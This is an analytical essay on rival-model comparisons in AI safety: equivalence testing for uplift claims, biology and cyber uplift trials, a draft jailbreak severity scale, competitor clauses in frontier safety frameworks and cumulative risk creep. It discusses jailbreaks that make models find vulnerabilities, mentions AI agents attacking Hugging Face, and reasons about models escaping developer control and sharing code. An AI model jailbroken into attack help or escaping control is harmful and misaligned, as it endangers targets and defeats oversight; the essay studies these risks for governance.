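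Testers can learn more from each run by counting the steps completed. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a run that stops at step 30 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. In the first round, both models averaged about 22 of the 32 steps, which is better evidence that they were close than their totals of 3 and 2 completed attacks. Completions may still matter more to an attacker who needs to reach the last step, and two models with the same average can differ in how often they reach it.

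### The test that a rival-model claim needs

In an ordinary significance test, a researcher assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. This suits a researcher who wants to show that a model gives uplift. To show that its model adds almost no uplift beyond a rival's, a developer needs to assume instead that the extra uplift is large enough to matter, and find enough evidence to reject that.

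The developer first has to state the margin, which is the largest extra uplift that wouldn't matter. It then runs both models and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the new model's success rate minus the rival's. If the top of the interval is below the margin, the developer can claim that the new model adds less than the margin. If the true difference is at or above the margin, the new model has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test uses only the upper end, and a 90% interval leaves 5% above it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test when it rules out a large difference in one direction, and an equivalence test when it rules out both. A rival-model claim usually needs only one direction, because it doesn't matter if the new model is less useful to attackers than its rival.

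For AISI's second round, the 90% interval for the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 runs from about −5 to +65 points. The interval includes zero, so the runs don't establish a difference, but it also extends far beyond a margin of 10 points, so they don't establish equivalence either.

If both models have a true success rate of p, and the margin is Δ, the number of independent runs needed for each model is roughly

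n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of passing if the models are equal. With p = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, n = 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.01, or about 260. The same calculation applies to trials with people, where n counts participants instead of runs.

| Margin | Runs per model, if both succeed about 30% of the time | Cost per model at $85 a run |
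| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 65 | $5,500 |
| 10 points | 260 | $22,000 |
| 5 points | 1,040 | $88,000 |
| 2 points | 6,490 | $550,000 |

The $85 is AISI's estimate for a 100-million-token attack with Opus 4.5. At that price, a large developer could easily afford the 10-point test. If each model had 260 runs and the rival succeeded 78 times, the new model could succeed up to 86 times and still pass. With 87 successes it would fail, because the top of the interval would be just above 10 points.

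The table assumes that the models are exactly equal. If the new model is really 5 points better, showing that the difference is below 10 takes about 1,080 runs per model. A developer that suspects its new model is slightly better should plan for the extra runs. Otherwise the test may be inconclusive, and the developer may be tempted to report that it "found no significant difference".

Choosing the margin is hard because it means deciding how much extra harm to accept. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they compare a new drug with an existing one. *Understanding Equivalence and Noninferiority Test* describes an HIV trial with a margin of 12 percentage points, in which 50.8% of patients responded to one drug and 51.3% to the other. That margin would be wide for cyberattacks. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage, a 10-point margin allows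 up to $100 million of extra damage. Limiting the extra damage to $20 million requires a 2-point margin and about 25 times as many runs. Developers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because a developer that has already seen a 9-point gap will find reasons to accept a 10-point margin.

Running both models 260 times on one network would also show only how they compare on that network. A developer making a general claim should therefore spread the runs over many tasks and treat the variation between tasks as a further source of uncertainty. AISI has only two simulated networks, which it calls ranges. On the other range, which no model had completed before, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

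Amazon's test of material uplift instead puts the burden of proof on showing uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise an existing plan. In a trial with 527 novices, only the radiological plans met this standard. The rule protects well against false alarms, but a smaller trial is less likely to reach significance, so a developer using the rule to clear its model would find it easier with fewer participants.

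### A large trial with no rival arm

Tests of models working alone leave out the person, who may misunderstand good advice or follow bad advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

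Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of the group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the range also includes a slight disadvantage and an uplift that most people would find worrying.

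A 10-point margin would be misleading here. A simple 90% interval for the difference in core completions runs from about −8 to +5 points, so the two groups would count as equivalent. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and a 10-point increase would mean two and a half times as many successes. When success is this rare, the margin should be much smaller or should be set as a limit on the ratio of the two rates.

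The trial can't test whether a rival's model can do the same. The internet group was not supposed to use AI, and people in the AI group could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the results include no separate success rate for each company's models. Sorting participants by the model they used most wouldn't solve this, because those who chose Claude may have differed from those who chose ChatGPT.

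A trial without a rival arm (a group that uses the competitor's model) can sometimes settle the question indirectly. If people do at most 3 points better with a new model than with the internet alone, they can do at most 3 points better with it than with a rival, provided the rival doesn't make them do worse than the internet alone. This works only when the total uplift is small, and only for the model in the trial. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result doesn't show that Fable 5's uplift is small.

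On computer-based biology tasks, the uplift was large enough that one model could have helped much more than another. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. They report that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high in the first group, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Because participants could use all the models, these results don't show whether some helped more than others.

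### Adding the missing arm

A trial that could test a rival-model claim would have three arms:

- the internet alone
- the internet and the competitor's model
- the internet and the new model

Comparing the second and third arms tests the claim, and comparing them with the first shows how much uplift the two models have in common. Researchers would assign people to the arms at random, give them the same training, and put both models behind the same interface with the names hidden. Both models should have their safeguards in the same state. The researchers would publish the equivalence margin and the main outcome measure before the trial starts. To learn whether the models are more dangerous together, they could add a fourth arm with access to both.

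The main obstacle is sample size, because at success rates near 30% each of the two AI arms needs about 260 people. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, and putting 520 people through the same programme would take about 81,000 hours of participants' time. Shorter tasks and outcomes that record partial progress would help.

Before it released Beam, Reflection ran a much smaller trial that included a rival model. Ten people without a science background had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus with help from Beam, and ten others did the same with Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and an expert graded the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

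One Beam user and two Kimi K3 users scored above zero. Reflection treats this as slight evidence that Beam is safer, while acknowledging that the sample was tiny and the difference was not statistically significant. That is reasonable, and Kimi K3 is the right kind of comparison for Reflection's claim that Beam adds little to what other open-weight models offer. But the sample is too small to establish that claim, since a simple 90% interval for the difference extends to about 16 points in Beam's disfavour.

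Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet. Reflection cites the outlier as a reason for caution about the averages, but for this kind of risk the outlier may be the most important result. If one novice in ten can score 56 with Kimi K3, it isn't very reassuring that most get zero. Ten people are too few to tell whether that novice's score was a fluke.

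Small trials can be justified when the aim is to learn how people use AI rather than to estimate a success rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that there is no objective way to set an optimal size for such studies, though a larger one is more likely to capture the important interactions. Observers might have learned a lot from watching the Kimi user who scored 56. But a developer that claims two models are equivalent is making a claim about success rates, so it needs enough participants to estimate them.

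Anthropic has run a trial with separate arms for two models, but both were its own. According to the Amazon and Nemesys framework, which lists earlier trials, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The ratio of these figures suggests that Opus 4 users did about 1.5 times as well as Sonnet 4 users. This comparison would have been impossible if participants had been free to use both models.

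### When the control group uses AI

Keeping control participants away from AI is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they may come across AI in search results or use a commercial chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

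Some people refuse to join a control group. When METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to repeat an earlier trial of how AI affects software developers' speed, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the trial for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that its data were unreliable and probably understated AI's current effect on speed.

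A rival arm avoids much of this difficulty, because everyone in it gets a capable model. The researchers still have to stop people from using the other arm's model, which would make the two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the true success rates are 40% with the new model and 30% with the rival. If a fifth of the people in each arm use the other model instead, the rates become 38% and 32%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The smaller gap makes uplift harder to detect but equivalence easier to show, which favours the developer.

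People who drop out can have the same effect if the researchers count them as failures in both arms. Hong and colleagues reported results for all participants and for the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. On the cell culture task, the AI group led by 13.5 points among all participants and by 17 points among the regular attenders. Neither figure is clearly the right one, since people who stay for eight weeks may be unusual, so a developer claiming equivalence should pass the test on both.

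## Company rules and laws that use the comparison

Very few developers will run a 520-person trial before deciding how to protect a model. But developers publish rules for making that decision, and several of these rules depend on what other companies' models can do.

The comparison can affect which dangers a company's rules cover, whether a particular model counts as dangerous, and how strong a dangerous model's safeguards must be. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses it to help decide which dangers to cover. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a new model heightens a risk, rather than when the model is only "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". It is unclear whether a rival's model counts as an existing tool, and Amazon's wording has the same gap.

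### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Once Fable 5 was back online, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could discuss them in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, up to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

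- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

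The sum of the four scores determines an initial level, which the reviewer may raise but not lower. The reviewer may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no near-term fix or has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating. This applies even to a technique that anyone can find, that needs no skill and that works on every kind of target, if it gives attackers nothing new. The earlier formula for marginal risk, N × U × H, likewise gives zero whenever the uplift U is zero.

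The capability gain score also depends on how usable the output is. It goes down if a jailbroken model produces many answers and only some of them work, because the attacker needs expertise to pick the good ones. To score 4, the maximum, the jailbreak has to produce expert-level output or speed up experts significantly, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In each of its three imagined cases, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw, and the model behaves in essentially the same way. Two of the cases take place in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so it rates the jailbreak as more severe in those cases than in the third, which involves a present-day model. The flaw is now well known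 and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain in the third case is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Suppose the jailbroken model finds the flaw 90% of the time. If an attacker without the model had almost no chance of finding it in December 2021, the uplift then was about 90 percentage points. Today a scanner finds the flaw every time, so the model gives no uplift.

Log4Shell is an easy case because defenders learned of the flaw from the same publicity as attackers and have had years to patch it. A harder case is an unreported flaw that a rival's model, released last week, can find. The capability gain from jailbreaking the first model is again zero, but nobody has patched the flaw. Both jailbreaks would be CJS-0, although the absolute risk is now small for Log4Shell and possibly large for the unreported flaw. A reviewer might want to raise the second rating because the flaw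 is new and serious, but it is unclear whether reviewers can still raise a rating once the scoring has stopped.

The order of the scoring also matters for a case like Amazon's. Anthropic says other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero. The scoring would then end before anyone considered breadth, even though the government's worry made sense only if the bypass was broad. A reviewer could avoid this by first trying the technique on hard tasks and then scoring capability gain on the most dangerous thing it unlocks, which the final version of the scale should probably require.

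### What Fable 5 should block

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It considers what other models can do only when the request is to find vulnerabilities. Such a request counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if they can. Requests for ransomware or other malware are prohibited even if a competitor's model would write it.

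A competitor's release can therefore loosen the rules for Fable 5. Once other widely available models can find a certain type of flaw, finding it moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one without Anthropic having to lower any threshold or announce anything.

Anthropic also has a second test, which doesn't depend on what rival models can do. It aims to block the search for very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top security experts can identify. If rival models learned to find those too, the first test would support allowing the search and the second would support blocking it. Anthropic doesn't say which test would take precedence.

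### Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards

The broader safety frameworks, which cover biological weapons and other severe dangers as well as hacking, can also refer to competitors. Williams and colleagues compiled the relevant passages as of October 2025. Three companies had clauses under which a competitor's weaker protections could justify weaker ones of their own:

| Framework | When it applies | Operative words | Conditions in the clause |
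| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of that |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate |
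| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Recommended security levels "may be adjusted" | None |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other tools or models earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. The effect can be much the same as lowering safeguards, but it is harder to see because the company doesn't have to change anything. If it finds that its model adds little to what a rival's can do, it never has to impose the safeguards. xAI had also published a framework by then, but Williams and colleagues don't list it among the "at least six" that refer to competitors' models.

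Anthropic's clause was much narrower to begin with. In its first policy, from 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. The broader clause arrived in October 2024 and was still there in May 2025. It could apply before the rival's model had even passed the threshold. For a while, then, Anthropic might have weakened its safeguards because of help that attackers couldn't yet get. (Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 with a third version of the policy.)

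Google DeepMind's clause is about protecting the model from theft, which is probably where the comparison works best. If anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, so expensive protection for the closed model's parameters achieves little. The argument is weaker if the other model is only available as an online service, because a thief would still have to steal it, even if its security is poor.

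Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the newer version still says that some measures work only if the whole industry takes them. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, though it could also become an excuse for not acting alone.

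### How much OpenAI's conditions restrict it

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to the comparison, but critics still objected to its clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's public summary described the trigger as another developer releasing a high-risk system, but section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework* requires only that the system has been developed. An unreleased model doesn't help an attacker who can't get it, so the condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from relying on one.

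The promise to stay more protective than the rival developer is weaker than it sounds. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, each with a 10% chance of success if a model helps them and 1% otherwise. The rival's safeguards stop 20% of the attackers who try to get help, and OpenAI's stop 95%. Half of the attackers know about the rival's model and can use it, while the other half use only OpenAI's.

Among those who can use the rival, 400 get help and 41 succeed. Among the rest, 25 get help and about 7 succeed, for a total of about 48. Suppose OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 25% of people. That is still more than the rival's stop, so OpenAI keeps its promise to be more protective. If the people whom the rival's safeguards stop can't get past OpenAI's either, nothing changes for those who can use the rival. Among the rest, 375 now get help and about 39 succeed. The total rises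 to about 80 successful attacks, two-thirds more than before.

The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would rule this out, but only if OpenAI knew that half of the attackers would never switch. A developer that assumed every attacker could use the rival's model would expect no change in risk.

Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Section 4.2 of the framework lists what the Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI committee, considers when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The list includes the "baseline risk from other deployments", which the group bases on other developers' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds and on public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't attach the conditions of section 4.3 to this review, so a rival's weak safeguards might change the outcome of an ordinary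 release decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

Section 4.3 still seems to be in force. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would revise the framework, after its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra apparently reached that level before the update.

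Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes its safeguards from training to release, but the company doesn't seem to have published a full rewrite of its Preparedness Framework by then.

Williams and colleagues don't report any company having used its clause by October 2025. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under its clause, which makes the clause easier to monitor than Google DeepMind's, which includes no such promise. OpenAI's August post doesn't mention relaxing safeguards because of a competitor. It describes stricter ones, including monitoring that takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it argued that rivals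 could do the same but then added a classifier, so it wasn't using its clause either.

### What a company would have to know first

Companies have a sensible reason for wanting these clauses, since safeguards are costly and may prevent little harm if a rival offers the same help. Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. Their objection is that a company has to establish three things before it can rely on a competitor's model, and each is difficult:

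1. The other model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. Its safeguards are weaker.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle to establish the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections without determining whether the model needed them. It explained that evaluations are inherently difficult and take longer as models approach a threshold. A company judging a competitor's model may have to rely on the competitor's publications, which can exaggerate what the model does or describe tests that aren't comparable with the company's own.

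The second is hard because many safeguards are invisible from outside. A company may keep its monitoring secret, and two companies can get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can rigorously measure how well their own safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which could help, but testing by mutual agreement is very different from trying to prove that a competitor has been careless.

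A company might underestimate a rival's model and keep safeguards that achieve little, or overestimate it and remove safeguards that were working. Competitive pressure pushes companies towards the second mistake, because removing safeguards saves money and may attract customers.

For deliberate misuse, the third claim depends partly on how hard it is to switch models and how attackers can combine them, as discussed earlier. It also depends on whether attackers know that the rival's model will help them. An obscure model may give dangerous advice for months without most would-be attackers noticing. If a company with a famous chatbot responds by lowering its own safeguards, it gives the same help to people who had never heard of the obscure model.

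The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. Suppose a chatbot with poor safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000. If a second company with ten million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it should expect about 100 such cases. The first company's bad record doesn't reduce that number, because these users aren't looking for harmful advice and wouldn't go elsewhere to get it.

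The problem is even worse for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model nearly doubles the risk, even though an equally dangerous one already exists. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

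OpenAI's clause applies to all of the framework's tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where the main danger is a rapid acceleration that people can't easily follow. It is hard to see how OpenAI could meet its own condition about overall risk in that category. The clause makes most sense for misuse by people who could easily switch to a competitor's model, and OpenAI could limit it to those cases without losing much.

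Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody treat such clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, though they don't call for a ban. They think companies, industry bodies and policymakers should have a role in working out when using the clauses would be responsible. They also worry about the effects of several companies lowering their safeguards in turn, each citing another to justify it.

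### California's law and OpenAI's second framework

Legislators can choose a baseline too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that a model gives if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook or website. Foundation models are the broad type of AI model that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude, so a rival's chatbot doesn't count as such a source. A developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent couldn't use this exclusion if the only other source of the explanation was Kimi K2.7.

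That makes the exclusion close to a pre-AI baseline for information, even though the law sets no date. The exclusion determines only what counts as a catastrophic risk, not how strong the safeguards must be.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company complies with this law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework and has no clause about competitors. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it without further measures, with no exception for risks that a rival's model already poses.

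For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the middle of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline excludes every modern chatbot. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a known agent with 2021 tools, 20% with the best rival model and 21% with OpenAI's new model. OpenAI would have to count an uplift of 19 points, rather than the 1 point its model adds over the rival.

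OpenAI is vaguer about hacking. A model is in the lowest tier if the help it gives is "equivalent to publicly available resources", but OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline year or whether those resources include publicly available AI models. The higher tiers are mostly defined by what a model can do. For instance, a model is in the top tier if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. On a plain reading, a competitor's ability to do the same wouldn't move the model to a lower tier.

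OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide how dangerous a model is for biology, but its Preparedness Framework allows a comparison with competitors' models when it decides how strong the safeguards should be. Anthropic made a similar split, with a 2023 baseline for the first decision. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond current legal requirements, so it could presumably use the competitor clause to relax those extra measures but not the ones in its legal framework. The clause may matter less than its critics feared, depending on how much of OpenAI's protection goes beyond the legal requirements.

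### The European code and liability

The European Union's code has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models, a comparison that sounds like a rival-model claim. METR's template for a company safety framework, which draws mainly on the code, gives such models their own section (METR, 2025). Under its legal framework, OpenAI checks every six months whether it needs to update the report on the risks of its most capable models, and it may skip the update for a model it considers similarly safe or safer under the code.

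This argument differs from the one Anthropic made in June. A developer that says its model is as safe as another is claiming that the model is safe enough. A developer that makes a rival-model claim may accept that its model is dangerous and argue only that withholding it would achieve little. If both models could write working malware, that would support the rival-model claim but not the claim that the model is safe enough.

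The code is less clear about whether a developer may use the second argument. According to Williams and colleagues, its security commitment appears to let a company judge risk relative to open-weight models, much as Google DeepMind's clause does. They find it less clear whether this extends to safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping users cause harm. They also say the EU's AI Act itself leaves open the question of competitors' models. A company that relies on a rival's closed model to justify weaker refusals in Europe is therefore taking a legal risk.

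Courts might not accept the comparison either. Many liability claims use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. A developer could answer that the attacker would have used another model. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker who spent a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four. If courts accepted that argument, no owner would be liable. Some jurisdictions have dropped the but-for test in such cases.

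The comparison with mines is imperfect because the worker was exposed at all five, whereas an attacker may have used only one company's model. It fits best when an attacker has used several models for the same crime. A company that lowers its safeguards after a competitor does may be in a particularly bad legal position, because its earlier safeguards show that it had foreseen the danger. Williams and colleagues raise this as a real possibility but don't attempt a full legal analysis, and the result would differ between countries.

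### Checks that depend on the distance from the closed frontier

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models, proposed using the comparison to decide how much testing an open-weight release needs. Under their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer would compare its model with the most capable closed ones:

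| Open-weight model's capability | Proposed checks |
| --- | --- |
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the community |

Testing is expensive, so most of it should go to the models that could add most to what attackers already have. The proposal also uses the comparison more cautiously than a clause for lowering safeguards does. It sets separate red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer should suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses one. The proposal doesn't appear to make an exception when a competitor's model has already crossed the same line.

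The middle of the scale is unclear. AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and the proposal doesn't specify whether that counts as level or well below. The distinction matters a lot to Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was one of the models AISI tested. If half a year counts as well below, the company's own models would usually qualify for the lightest checks. Setting the threshold as a number of months, or as a gap on agreed tests, would make the rule harder to interpret in a company's favour.

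A sudden advance in closed models would also change the required checks for an open one. Suppose an open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 62. The two are about level, so the open model gets standardised evaluations. A month later, before the open model's release, a new closed model scores 85. The open model now looks well below the frontier and might get a simplified evaluation, although it can do as much damage as before. If only a few vetted partners can use the new closed model, as with Mythos 5, most attackers have no better alternative than before. The frontier for this purpose should probably be the best model that attackers can use.

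Other parts of the proposal reduce the risk of approving a model on its rank alone. Under the proposal, developers should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after further training, and set lower danger thresholds for it than for a closed model. They should also plan for a professional team removing the safeguards and publishing the altered model, which ordinary users could then run without special skill. Developers should repeat the affected tests if they change the training data or give the model new tools.

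Concordia AI and Z.ai also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. Suppose a developer allows the attack success rate to rise by 2 percentage points per release, measured against the previous model. After ten releases, the rate could be 20 points higher, though no single comparison would have shown a rise of more than 2. Under the proposal, developers should periodically review whether the combined trend calls for a different release threshold, but there is no limit on the total increase.

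## What happens when every developer uses the others as its baseline

The build-up that Concordia AI and Z.ai warn about is faster when several developers measure themselves against one another, because each release raises the baseline for the other developers.

### Fifteen small steps

Suppose a rule lets a developer release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the expected harm from the best model already available. Harm from AI-assisted attacks starts at a hypothetical $100 million a year, and each new model adds the full 5%. After 15 releases the harm has roughly doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), even though every developer has followed the rule.

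| Releases so far | Expected harm per year | Added by the latest release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $105 million | $5 million |
| 15 | $208 million | $10 million |
| 30 | $432 million | $21 million |
| 45 | $899 million | $43 million |

A single developer that releases three models a year would take five years to reach 15. Five such developers would get there in one.

The last column grows because the rule limits only the percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. Its example is that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

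The doubling depends on three strong assumptions: every release is more useful to attackers than the best model before it, attackers switch to it, and defences don't improve. If only five of the 15 releases improve on the previous best, the harm rises by 28% instead of 108%. If better security cuts the harm by 3% between one release and the next, the harm after 15 releases is $132 million. If it cuts the harm by 5% each time, the harm ends slightly below where it started, at $96 million.

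Errors in testing can make the build-up faster. If attackers succeed 30% of the time, a 5% increase is only 1.5 percentage points, and a developer would need thousands of runs to rule out a larger increase. If developers mistook 10% increases for 5% increases and allowed them, 15 releases would multiply the harm by more than four.

A limit on each release also does little to stop a company that spreads an increase over several releases. A model that adds 50% would break the rule, but nine successive versions that each add 5% would add about as much in total. A yearly limit would prevent this, as long as all the companies share it. If five companies are each allowed 5% a year, the total can still rise by 28% a year.

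The Frontier Model Forum accepts that moving baselines may bring "risk creep". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, go further and warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the risk from AI grow exponentially. They are right if the allowance is a percentage. With a fixed allowance of $5 million per release, the harm would grow linearly, to $175 million after 15 releases and $325 million after 45. This growth is slower but still has no upper limit.

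Raman and colleagues think comparing a new model with other available ones can be valuable, but that it shouldn't be the only comparison, because models without adequate safeguards are already widespread. They are strictest about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. They argue that a developer can't justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

Standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing business. The least careful company then sets the standard for everyone.

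### Two models that are each enough

The problem doesn't need 15 releases. Two models will do, if each is good enough for the attack.

| Models available (invented figures) | Expected harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | $10 million |
| A only | $100 million |
| B only | $100 million |
| Both | $100 million |

Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would change nothing, but withdrawing both A and B would prevent $90 million of harm a year.

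Separate assessments give the wrong total whichever baseline the developers choose. If each developer measures its model against the other's, both find no increase, and the total is zero. If they measure against a world without AI, each finds an increase of $90 million, and the total is $180 million, twice the true increase. A joint assessment, which compares having both models with having neither, gives the correct total of $90 million.

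*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach to cyberattacks. For scenarios ranging from phishing to espionage, it estimates the risk with no significant use of AI, then the risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. A company can't reduce the difference by arguing that a competitor's model can do the same, but the difference doesn't show how much each company contributed to the increase.

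One way to divide it, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average what each model adds over the possible orders of arrival. Whichever model comes first adds $90 million and the other adds nothing, so A and B average $45 million each.

Averaging over the order of arrival also works when the models differ. Suppose the harm is $10 million with neither model, $100 million with A alone, $60 million with B alone and $110 million with both. A adds $90 million if it comes first and $50 million if it comes second, so its average share is $70 million. B adds $50 million or $10 million, so its average share is $30 million. Together the shares account for the whole $100 million increase. A rival baseline treats each model as the last to arrive, so it assigns $50 million to A, $10 million to B and the remaining $40 million to neither.

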